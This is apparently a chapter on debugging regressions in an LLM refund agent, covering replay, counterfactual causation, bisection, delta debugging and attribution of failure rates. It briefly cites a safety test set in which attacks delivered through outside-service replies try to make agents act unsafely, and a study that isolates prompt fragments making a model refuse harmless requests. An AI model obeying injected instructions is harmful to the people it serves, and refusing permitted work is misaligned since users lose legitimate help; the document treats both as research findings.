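It is harder to say what would have happened in one particular run. The shop can rerun the request without the new prompt line, but a better result might come from luckier random draws. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore require identical replay under shared randomness for such claims. An unchanged rerun has to reproduce the original before the shop can learn anything from a changed one. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because if the changed run writes one extra word early on, the random number that determined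 the choice of tool in the original may be used to choose a comma instead.

When the claim is about failure rates, reruns of the unchanged agent can differ from one another as long as they fail about as often as the original agent. The shop then needs to run both versions as many times as the sample-size formula requires. Most questions about which change raised the failure rate can be answered this way, without an identical replay, which customers of a hosted model often can't get. But the rerun still has to resemble the live system. If the live refund tool sometimes times out and the test copy never does, the agent may fail at a different rate in testing.

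### Restored copies that differed from the original

An investigator can save the state of a long run partway through and continue from there instead of starting again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, of Salesforce AI Research, tested how faithfully this reproduces the original run. They used a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed script so that all the randomness came from the tools. They saved snapshots at 24 points and restored five copies of each, using the same seed as the live run. They used a digital fingerprint to confirm that each copy was identical to its snapshot.

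The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed. Unrelated random draws would have produced about as many differences.

The snapshots did not record how far the live run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so each copy started the sequence from the beginning. As a result, the copies had the same tool failures as each other, but not the same ones as the live run. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the live run. Rebuilding the state by repeating all the earlier steps with the same seed also worked.

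A team that compared its restored copies only with one another would have trusted all of them, so the check has to compare them with the original run too. It also has to cover more than the final grade, which never changed because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A real model might have reacted to an extra error message by doing something else, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers want anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event in a run to report how well their restored copies match.

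Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the result of a replay depends on what the investigator compares. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and executed the agents' saved code again without calling a model. With the original settings, 42 runs matched on printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random numbers before every step, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches under the original settings were only differences in the expiry times of login tokens, temporary passes that let an agent use an account. When printed output was left out of the comparison, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

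Two copies can also match on every check and still behave differently later. In one case, 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens in one copy and the same token 20 times in the other. Liu and Lu cancelled the latest token in each copy, then used the first one to change a playlist. This worked in the copy with different tokens, but the app refused the request in the other copy because the first token was also the latest and had just been cancelled.

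### Record and replay

Record and replay reduces these problems by reusing the unpredictable inputs from the original run. Software saves what comes in from outside, such as the model's outputs, the tools' results and the time, then supplies the saved values during the replay. Engineers have long debugged ordinary programs this way. A full replay of the refund agent calls neither the model nor the tools, so it can't pay a customer twice.

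A recording contains only the results of tool calls that the agent made in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends setting a rule in advance for calls that are not in the record. If a new prompt makes the refund agent look up a warranty, for example, the replay could stop, or it could query a frozen copy of the shop's database. The shop has to reset that copy between runs if the agent can change the data.

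Full replay also can't test a repair, because it returns the old results without running the new code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool for cut-point replay, which runs chosen parts of the agent live and takes the rest from the record. Developers mark each place where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle saves the input and output each time the agent reaches a marked place, and it numbers repeated visits so that a developer can select, say, only the second model call.

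Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small recorded failures. In one, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent confuses dollars with shares and sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's first output from the record, including the bad order, then runs the trading tool and the second model call live. With the original tool, the sale goes through and the test fails. A repaired tool that limits the value of a trade blocks the sale, and the test passes.

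The other five failures are a refund whose amount came from the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a live file. In all six cases, the cut-point test failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired tool and a version with a harmless edit. A test that replayed everything from the record failed all three versions because it always returned the original bad result.

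The researchers also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing one comparison with another. Cut-point tests detected 51 of these changes and full replay detected none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference with the recorded input, and 31 affected only details that the tests ignored, such as a status label. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording covers only one input, so a change that breaks refunds for other orders could still pass the tests.

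Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests themselves. Each example has only two model calls and one tool call, and uses a fixed stand-in for the model. Full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row, which shows that the recording works but gives little evidence about live runs with a real model. Chronicle detects when the agent passes a recorded boundary more or fewer times than before, but not when it does the same things in a different order. If a developer forgets to mark a call to a clock or database, that call runs live.

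Of the shop's four changes, cut-point replay would help most with the refund tool's new format. The shop could send last week's recorded calls to the new tool in a test account and see how the results differ. To find out whether the model misreads the new results, the shop would have to run the next model call live many times. The recorded model outputs can't show the effect of a new model or prompt because they came from the old ones.

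### What a repeatable agent would still not tell the shop

Suppose the shop could make every run exactly repeatable, and a bad refund comes out right when it reruns the agent without the new prompt line. The line caused the failure in a narrow sense, but adding a space might have fixed the refund too. Any edit slightly changes the numbers the model computes, which can change its choice between two almost equally likely tokens early in the run.

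*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports tests of agents working in Polish at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. When the researchers repeated one set of 80 runs, all 80 results were identical. But when the same prompt appeared twice in a test suite, the two outputs differed in 80 of 180 pairs. The cause may have been each prompt's position in the suite, which has nothing to do with the task. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters substantially altered models' scores.

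Bellibatlu and colleagues describe repeated runs with a fixed seed as "one draw repeated". Five identical failures with one seed are no more evidence than one failure. To find out whether the new line causes failures, the shop has to vary things that should not matter, such as the seed and the spacing, and check whether the agent still fails more often with the line than without it.

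## What it means for a change to be the cause

Suppose the shop has established that its agent got worse. People in this position usually reason as follows:

- The agent worked before and now fails more often.
- Only X has changed.
- So X is the cause.

According to *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on running large computer systems, a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it, such as a new configuration or a different kind of request. Recent changes are therefore a good place to start looking, but each step of this argument can fail.

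An agent can fail more often in a given week by chance, and anyone who changed something just before that week is likely to get the blame. Statistics are needed to judge whether the agent's failure rate has really risen.

"Only X has changed" usually means that X is the only change the speaker knows about. To be certain of this, the shop would need a complete record of changes, and Google advises logging new versions and settings at every layer of a system. The shop can log changes to its own prompt and harness, but not to the provider's serving software or the habits of the shop's customers. The claim is false for the refund agent, since the shop already knows of four changes.

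The conclusion can also be wrong because the environment changed. Google describes an app that suddenly became almost ten times slower. The slowdown began on a Saturday, when nobody was deploying anything, and the latest releases were days old. Engineers noticed that one kind of database call had increased at the same time and suspected a missing index. They dropped that theory when they found images had slowed down too, since the images did not come from the database.

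The app had an old bug that stored a new permission record whenever anyone visited a certain address. An automated security scanner visited that address thousands of times in half an hour, and the app then checked all those records on every request. An engineer who looked only at the app's releases would not have found a change that explained the problem.

Even if X is the only thing that changed, it may have exposed an older fault, as the longer order records did when the agent refunded the old coat.

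### Reverting one change

A better test is to revert one change in this week's configuration, keep everything else the same and measure the failure rate again. If removing the new prompt line lowers the rate from 20% to 18%, the line adds two percentage points to the failure rate in this week's configuration. Someone who only compared this week's rate with last week's 8% would have attributed the whole twelve-point increase to the line.

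This is a counterfactual test, because the result depends on what would have happened had one thing been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973 and later adapted it to random processes. In the later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent's run by resampling one step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

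A trace can't replace this comparison. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied a set of safety tests in which attackers try to make agents do something unsafe. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks the researchers could classify. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the designers built the tests, rather than agents trusting such replies too much.

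A change in the failure rate doesn't show what caused a particular failure, since some requests would have failed anyway. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests single failures by replacing one step of a failed run and rerunning everything after it. It counts the step as the cause if at least one of several replacements leads to success. When the agent's outputs are sampled randomly, this rule can identify a harmless step as the cause. If the agent has an even chance of success from that point, three replacements will produce at least one success 88% of the time, even if the original step was fine.

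### How many failures the changes caused

Suppose a customer complains about one of this week's bad refunds. The shop can't be certain that last week's configuration would have handled the refund correctly, but it can put limits on the probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that a run would have succeeded without a change, given that the change was made and the run failed.

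If p₁ is the failure rate with the change and p₀ is the rate without it, then

PN ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that this is the best lower bound the two rates can give. With the shop's four changes together, 20 out of 100 requests failed, and 8 would have failed without them. Even if all 8 are among the 20, the other 12 would not have failed without the changes, so the lower bound is (20 − 8)/20, or 60% of the failures. The true share could be as high as 100%, because the 8 might be different requests that the changes fixed.

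The bound is exact if the changes never rescue a request that would otherwise have failed. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. In the shop's test, two requests that failed last week pass now. If the agent always handled the same request the same way, those would be rescues, and the share of failures due to the changes would be 14 out of 20, or 70%.

The bound also assumes no confounding, which here means that p₀ is the rate at which this week's requests would have failed without the changes. Live traffic could easily break this condition. If the sale brought in harder requests, last week's failure rate would be too low to use as p₀, and the bound would be too high. The shop's fixed test set avoids that problem, but the 60% still includes the effect of anything else that changed unnoticed. The 60% is also calculated as if the measured rates were exact. With 100 requests a week,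 the 95% confidence interval for the bound runs from about 13% to 82%.

Courts have often held a product responsible for an injury if it more than doubles the risk, because PN is then above 50%. A smaller increase doesn't show that PN is below 50%, as Tian and Pearl illustrate with an invented lawsuit. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who receive a drug die, compared with 14 of 1,000 who don't, so the trial alone shows only that PN is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, patients choose for themselves, and 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the drug must have killed the two users who died. A shop could see the same pattern if its staff chose which requests to send to a new version of the agent.

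Random sampling makes monotonicity much harder to satisfy. Suppose a request fails 5% of the time in the old configuration and 15% in the new one. The changes made failure more likely, but the old agent will still sometimes fail where the new one succeeds. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that strict monotonicity requires every request to be certain either to fail with the changes or to succeed without them.

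They propose the weaker assumption that the changes don't lower any request's chance of failing. For the shop, their formula gives a PN between 60% and about 96%. If all requests were equally difficult, PN would be 92%, because any failed request would have had a 92% chance of succeeding in the old configuration. PN gets closer to 60% as failures concentrate on a few requests that would have failed either way.

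### When two changes combine

For a single incident, lawyers use the but-for test. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test works well when one change is responsible for the whole failure, but it can give odd answers when two changes contributed.

Suppose new tool descriptions add 10,000 tokens to the agent's prompt, and new examples in the system prompt add 6,000. If the prompt gets too long, the harness compacts the conversation and sometimes loses the purchase date, which raises the failure rate from 8% to 20%. The effect of each change depends on how much spare room there was:

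| Spare room | Tool descriptions only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 tokens | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| 8,000 tokens | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| 5,000 tokens | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With 12,000 tokens to spare, the two changes do harm only together. Reverting either one removes the whole 12-point increase, so each passes the but-for test. Their effects therefore add up to 24 points, twice the actual increase. Shapley values, explained in the next section, are one way to divide the 12 points between the changes.

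With 5,000 tokens to spare, either change is enough to cause the failure, so neither passes the but-for test. A team that reverts one change, sees no improvement, restores it and then tries the other would wrongly rule out both. It would have found the problem by adding each change separately to last week's configuration. But that method would find nothing with 12,000 tokens to spare, so the shop needs to test both by reverting each change and by adding each one to the old configuration.

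Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl amended the but-for test in *Causes and Explanations* (2001, revised 2005). They describe a situation with variables, such as whether the harness compacted the conversation, and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. They then apply the but-for test after setting some variables other than the suspected cause to chosen values, within certain limits. For example, the shop could suppose that the new examples were absent and ask whether the tool descriptions would then have made a difference.

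Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows only the values that the other variables actually had. Under this version, a change or set of changes caused a failure if:

- the changes and the failure both happened;
- undoing the changes would have prevented the failure, with some of the other variables perhaps held at their actual values;
- no smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

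When either change alone is enough to make the agent fail, the 2001 and 2005 definitions count each one as a cause. The 2015 definition counts the pair as the cause and each change as part of it. That matches the repair, since the shop has to revert both changes.

With 8,000 tokens to spare, the tool descriptions alone are the cause under the 2015 definition. Under the earlier definitions, the examples are also a cause if the descriptions could have been, say, 5,000 tokens long, because the examples would then have pushed the prompt over the limit. So the answer depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. Halpern discusses the same problem using an example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. He admits that the right answer is unclear.

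### When one change hides another

One change can also cause a failure before another change can cause one. Suppose the new model misreads the returns policy and refuses a refund that was due. If it had read the policy correctly, it would have called the refund tool, misunderstood the new result format and paid twice. The run would still have failed with the old model, so the model change does not pass the but-for test.

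Philosophers call this pre-emption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but most people still say that Suzy broke it. Her throw is also a cause under Halpern's definition, which lets us hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. In the refund case, we can hold fixed that the agent never misread the tool's result. The run would then have succeeded without the new model, so the model is a cause. The new format is not, because the agent refused the refund before the format could have any effect.

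If the shop reverts the model and the failure rate barely moves, the new model may still have caused many of the earlier failures, and the new format may now be causing others in their place. The shop should compare the new traces with the old ones before it reinstates the new model.

The answer depends on whether the causal model includes the intermediate steps. If the shop recorded only the two changes and the final failure, this case would look the same as the one in which either change is enough. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements of actual causation are subjective because they depend on the choice of causal model. Two investigators may therefore agree on every fact but disagree about the cause because they chose different variables.

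A change can also prevent, and so hide, the harm another change would cause. Suppose the new prompt line makes the agent check every amount against the order, which catches mistakes caused by the refund tool's new format. The failure rate stays at 8%, so both changes seem harmless. Months later someone deletes the line to save tokens, and the rate jumps to 20%. Under the but-for test and all three of Halpern and Pearl's definitions, the deletion and the new format are both causes. A search of recent changes would probably find only the deletion.

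These definitions also mostly assume that the variables determine the outcome exactly, but a sampled agent's output depends partly on chance. A change can cause a particular failure while making failures less likely overall. A new model might reduce the failure rate from 8% to 5% and still mishandle a few requests that the old one got right. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a patient who has surgery to prevent a heart attack and suffers one because of the surgery. Researchers have tried to extend the definitions to random processes, but for a sampled agent, claims about failure rates are easier to support than claims about the cause of a particular failure.

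### Old faults and missed updates

In the coat case, the bad refund required both the longer order record and the harness's 2,000-character limit. Both are causes under the but-for test and under Halpern and Pearl's definitions, but only the longer record is a recent change.

The but-for test also counts many other things as causes, including the customer's decision to buy a coat. Lewis accepted this and thought that people mention the causes that interest them. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) instead adds assumptions about what normally happens. Unusual events still count as causes, but ordinary ones, such as buying a coat, do not.

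Critics object that "normal" has no single meaning, since it can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. An investigator who uses the first meaning will pick the longer record as the cause, because records had been short for eight months. One who uses the second will pick the 2,000-character limit, even though it had been there all along, because a harness should not drop text without warning.

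The same problem arises when the failure comes from an omission. Suppose the system prompt gives customers 30 days to return an item. The shop cuts this to 14 days for the sale, but nobody updates the prompt, and the agent starts approving late returns. Reverting the model, the prompt or the tool doesn't stop the failures, because none of those changes caused them. Correcting the prompt would stop them, so by the but-for test the missed update is a cause.

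By that test, though, everyone who could have updated the prompt and didn't is equally a cause. Philosophers illustrate this problem with a gardener who fails to water an absent owner's flowers. The flowers would also have survived if the Queen had watered them, but hardly anyone blames the Queen, because watering them was the gardener's job. Similarly, to single out one missed update as the cause, the shop has to know whose job it was to keep the prompt in line with the policy.

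### Cause, remedy and responsibility

Suppose the new prompt line tells the agent to repeat a refund unless the tool's result contains the word "OK". A payment company runs the tool, and its new format uses "completed" instead, so the agent pays some customers twice. Either change would have been harmless alone, so both are causes. The prompt line is much easier to revert, because the shop can delete it in a minute but can't restore the payment company's old format. The payment company may still be responsible if it had promised notice of such changes.

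The shop should delete the line before it finishes investigating. Google tells its engineers to get a failing system working first and diagnose it afterwards, while saving logs and other evidence. When its engineers couldn't explain why the app had slowed down, they advised the customer to move it to more powerful machines, which made it fast enough for a launch the following week. The original machines hadn't caused the slowdown, so a remedy can work without revealing the cause. Going back to an old model might reduce the refund agent's failures only because the old model handles the tool's new format better.

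The law also separates causing harm from being responsible for it. In *Causation in the law*, Moore (2001) describes how a court first asks whether an act caused the harm in fact, usually with the but-for test, and then whether the connection is close enough to justify liability. When several acts would each have been enough to cause the harm, some legal theorists ask instead whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. This is often called the NESS test. With 5,000 tokens to spare, the tool descriptions and the examples would each pass it.

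An extension of Halpern and Pearl's account measures responsibility by degree. A change's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the outcome to depend on that change. If two changes were made and either was enough to cause the failure, each has a responsibility of one half. Blame also depends on what people knew at the time. The warehouse team's longer records helped cause the bad coat refund, but if nobody had told the team about the 2,000-character limit, the team deserves little or no blame.

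## Searching for the responsible change

To find the responsible change, an investigator builds configurations that contain only some of the changes and measures how often the agent fails in each. The sample-size formula gave about 140 runs per configuration, so at $5 per run, each measurement costs the refund shop about $700. The usual procedures differ in how many configurations they need and in the assumptions they require.

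| Procedure | Configurations for 4 changes | For 64 changes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the latest change | 1 | 1 | The latest change is responsible |
| Revert each change alone | 4 | 64 | No other change would cause the failure by itself |
| Bisect the history | 2 | 6 | The failure rate rose once and stayed up |
| Delta debugging | 2 to 6 | 6 to 126 | Adding a change never hides a failure |
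| Test every combination | 16 | 18 billion billion | Every combination can run |

The shop should rerun last week's configuration before reverting anything. If that configuration now fails on 20% of requests too, the cause lies outside what the shop deployed, and a rollback won't help. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) describe a similar check at Google in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*. They distrust any finding that a code change caused a failure if the old version no longer passes, and they repeat the check 17 hours later.

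Suppose the shop runs last week's model, prompt and tool on this week's prices and order records, and the agent fails on 8% of requests, as before. Then the sale (E) did not raise the rate by itself. The shop keeps using the sale's data in the remaining tests, which leaves three changes to test: the new model (M), the new prompt line (P) and the refund tool's new format (T).

### Reverting one change at a time

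Suppose the model changed on Monday, the tool on Tuesday and the prompt on Thursday. The shop reverts the prompt line first because it is the latest change, and the failure rate stays at 20%. It then restores the line and reverts the other two changes one at a time. The rate falls to 10% with the old model and to 9% with the old tool format.

These falls of 10 and 11 points add up to 21, although the failure rate rose by only 12. Adding the changes one at a time to last week's configuration gives a total that is too low. The new model adds one point, the new format two and the prompt line none, so they seem to explain only 3 of the 12 points. The totals disagree because most of the rise occurs only when the new model and the new format are used together.

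tianpan.co's *Multi-Axis Agent Bisection*, a blog post for engineers, describes a team that reverts the model, the prompt and the search index in turn and sees its tests fail every time. The post blames an interaction between two changes. But as the example of the overlong prompt showed, reverting either change fixes a failure that needs both. The team's results fit two changes that are each harmful enough alone, or a cause that nobody reverted.

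Reverting one change at a time can also show that several parts matter without showing which matters most. In *YouRA* (2026), a study of a research agent, removing any of four components significantly lowered the agent's score across 30 pairings of model and task. The differences between the four drops were too small to rank the components.

### Bisecting an ordered history

When there are many changes in a known order, bisection needs far fewer tests than reverting each one. The investigator tests the version halfway between the last good one and the first known bad one. If that version is good, the responsible change came after it; otherwise, the change produced that version or an earlier one. Each test halves the range, so 64 changes need six tests. *Time Travel* (2025) states the assumption that every version before the responsible change is good and every version from that change onwards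 is bad.

Agents can accumulate many changes quickly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five harnesses for coding agents, which averaged from 2.8 to 34 code changes a day, depending on the harness. At those rates, 64 changes take between two days and about three weeks. All the regressions the paper documented in one harness had passed the project's automated checks, so a bisection that relied on those checks would have missed them.

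An agent's model, prompt and tools each have their own history, which makes bisection harder, according to a post on tianpan.co. The shop can merge these histories into one sequence by date if it recorded the full configuration of every run. The post recommends logging the exact model version that an alias points to, the prompt version, a fingerprint of the tool definitions and the sampling settings.

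Bisection finds the change that completed a harmful combination, so its result can depend on the order of the changes. The refund agent's failure rate rose from 8% to 9% with the new model and then to 20% with the new tool format, so bisection identifies the format as the responsible change. If the tool format had changed first, the rate would have risen from 8% to 10% and then to 20%, and bisection would have identified the model.

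Bisection can also mislead when performance declines gradually. Suppose six changes each add two percentage points to the failure rate, taking it from 8% to 20%, and the shop calls any version above 15% bad. Bisection identifies the fourth change as the culprit because it took the rate from 14% to 16%, even though each of the other five raised the rate by the same amount.

### When the tests are noisy

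According to openSUSE's *git stochastic bisection*, a single wrong result can send bisection to an unrelated part of the history. If each of the six comparisons is right 95% of the time, all six are right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

The simplest remedy is to run each version more times. If the shop knows that good versions fail on 8% of requests and bad ones on 20%, it needs about 90 runs to classify a version with 95% reliability, or 540 for the whole search. With about 175 runs per version, or 1,050 in total, each classification is 99% reliable and the whole search is right about 94% of the time.

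In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) worked out how much better a search can do. Ignoring smaller terms, their formula gives about 270 runs for the shop's 64 changes. However, their algorithm beat simple repetition only on histories of about 1,000 versions or more, so repetition is a reasonable choice for the shop. They also assume that the failure rate never falls from one version to the next, which is untrue if some changes improve the agent.

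Google's method keeps a probability for each suspected change instead of ruling changes out. Henderson and colleagues designed it for flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when the code is fine, so it also keeps a probability that no change is responsible. Suppose there are four suspected changes and good code fails the test 10% of the time. The search starts with a 20% probability for each of these five possibilities. If the test fails after the second change, the probability rises to about 43% for each of the first two changes and falls to about 4% for each of the other possibilities.

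Ordinary bisection would have permanently ruled out the last two changes. In slides on the method, Dorward, Johnston and colleagues (2021) point out that a search can never recover once it assigns the real culprit zero probability. Google's method leaves some probability on the later changes, so further tests can correct the mistake. It chooses each test near the point that splits the remaining probability in half.

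Henderson and colleagues compared their method with ordinary bisection on 13,600 test failures at Google. When a failure had a culprit, their method found it 97.5% of the time and bisection 96.1%. The larger gain came from the roughly 40% of failures that had no culprit. The reference answers came from Google's production system, which uses the same method. They had been checked with extensive reruns, but the choice of cases may still favour the method.

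The method has to be modified for agents because it assumes that broken code never passes. The refund agent still handles 80% of requests correctly after the harmful changes, so one success would wrongly clear every change made up to that point. *Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a tool by the developer hauntsaninja that doesn't make this assumption. If the failure rate is 8% before the culprit and 20% after it, a failed run multiplies the odds that the culprit is already in the tested version by 2.5, and a successful run multiplies them by 0.87. The tool can also estimate the two rates during the search, but it still assumes that the rate changed only once.

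Prior knowledge can shorten the search. Google's system gives more weight to changes in files closely connected to the failing test, and *BISCEPTER* (2026) applies a similar idea to large software systems where each test takes substantial resources. Someone searching a harness's history could start with the code that communicates with the model or manages its context, because Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to those parts were most often associated with worse results.

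### Delta debugging

Bisection looks for one change, but delta debugging can find a combination. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced the method for ordinary software. The basic version works as follows:

1. List the changes between a configuration that works and one that fails.
2. Split the list in half. Add each half separately to the working configuration and test it.
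3. If one half causes the failure, discard the other half and repeat from step 2.
4. If neither half causes it, the failure needs changes from both. Search each half in turn, keeping all of the other half applied.
5. Stop when each search has reached a single change.

Suppose the shop counts a configuration as failing if its failure rate is above 15%. It first tests M alone, which gives 9%, and then P and T together, which give 10%. Neither configuration fails, so the harmful combination must include M and at least one of P and T. The shop then keeps M in place and finds that adding P gives 9% and adding T gives 20%. It has identified M and T as the harmful combination after testing four configurations.

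Zeller's main example was the debugger GDB, which stopped working properly with Zeller's graphical front end after an upgrade. The new release had 178,000 changed lines, which Zeller's software grouped into 8,721 changes. Testing those one by one would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging took 470 tests and 48 hours, or 289 tests and 20 hours when the software kept related changes together.

The failure occurred because GDB had changed "Arguments" to "Argument list" in one message, and the front end could not read the new wording. An agent that misreads a tool's new format has much the same problem, although a language model may misread it only some of the time.

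The basic method makes three assumptions, and agents can break all of them:

- **Adding changes never hides a failure.** The earlier example of a prompt line that catches the refund tool's mistakes breaks this assumption. Zeller shows that the method still finds a cause in such cases, but it may include changes that aren't needed.
- **There is only one cause.** If two separate sets of changes can each cause the failure, the method finds one of them. The shop has to revert that set and search again.
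- **Every combination works well enough to test.** The new prompt might tell the agent to use a tool that the old tool list lacks. Zeller's extended method tries smaller groups of changes when a test gives no usable result, at the cost of more tests.

Noise also makes the search less reliable. If each of the refund agent's four comparisons has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 81%.

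Researchers also use delta debugging within a single prompt. *DDOR* (2026) isolates the smallest fragment that makes a model refuse a harmless request, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses the technique to cut down the worked examples in a prompt. Once the shop knew that a long prompt revision was responsible, it could apply delta debugging to that revision.

### Testing every combination

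With three changes, the shop can afford to test all eight combinations. Statisticians call this a full factorial design.

| Changes made | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| M | 9% |
| P | 8% |
| T | 10% |
| M and P | 9% |
| M and T | 20% |
| P and T | 10% |
| M, P and T | 20% |

The prompt line makes no difference in any combination. The new model alone adds one point and the new format alone adds two, so the rate with both would be 11% if their effects added up. It is 20%, so the interaction accounts for the other 9 points. The traces might show, for example, that the old model handled the new format correctly, while the new model reads a completed refund as a failed one and tries again.

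At 140 runs per combination, the full design takes 1,120 runs and costs $5,600. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction is about 1.5 to 16.5 points. Each change's average effect is easier to measure, because the shop can compare all the runs with the change to all the runs without it.

The shop could include the sale as a fourth change and still test only eight combinations, those with an even number of changes: none, each of the six possible pairs, and all four. This half-sized design can't fully separate the interactions. For example, its estimate of the interaction between M and T also includes any interaction between P and E. The shop would have to judge which was more likely, or run a few more combinations to find out.

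### Dividing the 12 points

Managers may still want to know how much of the rise each change caused. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a change's average added effect over all the orders in which the changes could have been made. Three changes have six possible orders:

| Order | Added by M | Added by P | Added by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, P, T | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| M, T, P | 1 | 0 | 11 |
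| P, M, T | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| P, T, M | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| T, M, P | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| T, P, M | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **0** | **6.5** |

In the first row, M raises the rate from 8% to 9%, P leaves it there, and T raises it to 20%. The three averages add up to 12 points. M and T each get their separate effect plus half of the 9-point interaction.

The one-point gap between M and T means little because, with 140 runs per combination, each value has a margin of error of about four points either way.

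The values also don't tell an engineer what to revert. The shop can remove most of the 12-point rise by reverting either the model or the format. Reverting the model lowers the failure rate by 10 points, although its Shapley value is only 5.5. Very different situations can even give the same Shapley values:

| Situation | M alone | T alone | Both | Shapley values (M, T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mainly together | 9% | 10% | 20% | 5.5, 6.5 |
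| Effects add up | 13.5% | 14.5% | 20% | 5.5, 6.5 |
| Either is enough | 19% | 20% | 20% | 5.5, 6.5 |

Reverting one change nearly solves the problem in the first situation, roughly halves the extra failures in the second and does almost nothing in the third. To choose a repair, the shop needs the failure rate of each configuration it could switch to. It also has to consider what it would lose with each reversion, such as the new model's improvements on other requests.

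### How often parts of an agent interact

In May 2026, Liu, in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each was a block of text in the prompt. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 questions that required facts from more than one article. Liu then repeated some combinations ten times with different random seeds. Higher scores are better:

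| Additions | First run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

In the first run, adding either reasoning or reflection alone to the agent with tools lowered its score, but adding both left the score almost unchanged. If the two effects had added up, the score with both would have been 0.145 instead of 0.271, a gap of 0.126. Over the ten runs the gap was only 0.045, so much of the gap in the first run was probably luck.

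The best combination also depended on the task. On a set of school maths problems, the agent solved 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, compared with 24% with all five additions and 22% with tools alone. Changing the model could reverse an addition's effect. Reflection lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 in the first run but raised the score of the larger Llama 3.1 70B by the same amount. An old prompt instruction could therefore begin to help or harm after a model upgrade.

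Other results in the study suggest that interactions matter less. A statistical model without interactions explained 91.6% of the variation in the 32 scores, and it predicted held-out scores better than a model with interactions between pairs. Most of that fit comes from the presence of tools, which alone accounts for about 86% of the variation. Agents without tools also lacked the command for submitting an answer. Liu also picked out the 20 cases in which an addition's effect on a larger combination most exceeded its effect on a smaller one. In 18 of them, the addition harmed the smaller combination and helped the larger one, but none of the 20 was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

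The interference also shrank in a stronger model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five additions scored 0.398, a difference well within the noise. The agents in the study could take only four steps, and most of the models were small and are now old. The study shows that investigators shouldn't assume effects add up, but it doesn't establish how often changes interact in current agents.

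*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the most useful addition depended on the task, in this case for a coding agent that prepares input files for scientific simulations. With one simulator, the most useful addition was a check that stopped the agent from finishing before all the required files existed. With another, memory and document search helped most. An investigator who tested an addition on only one kind of task could therefore wrongly conclude that it made no difference.

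### Configurations that nobody can test

All these methods need old versions that still run. V8's *Flake bisect*, a guide to a tool for testing Google's JavaScript engine, notes that a search stops if the older builds are no longer on the server. The same problem arises with agents when a provider retires a model. If the refund shop lost access to its old model, it could test only the four combinations that include M. It would see failure rates of 9% without the new tool format and 20% with it, so it would know that reverting the format works, but it couldn't discover that the format was nearly harmless with the old model.

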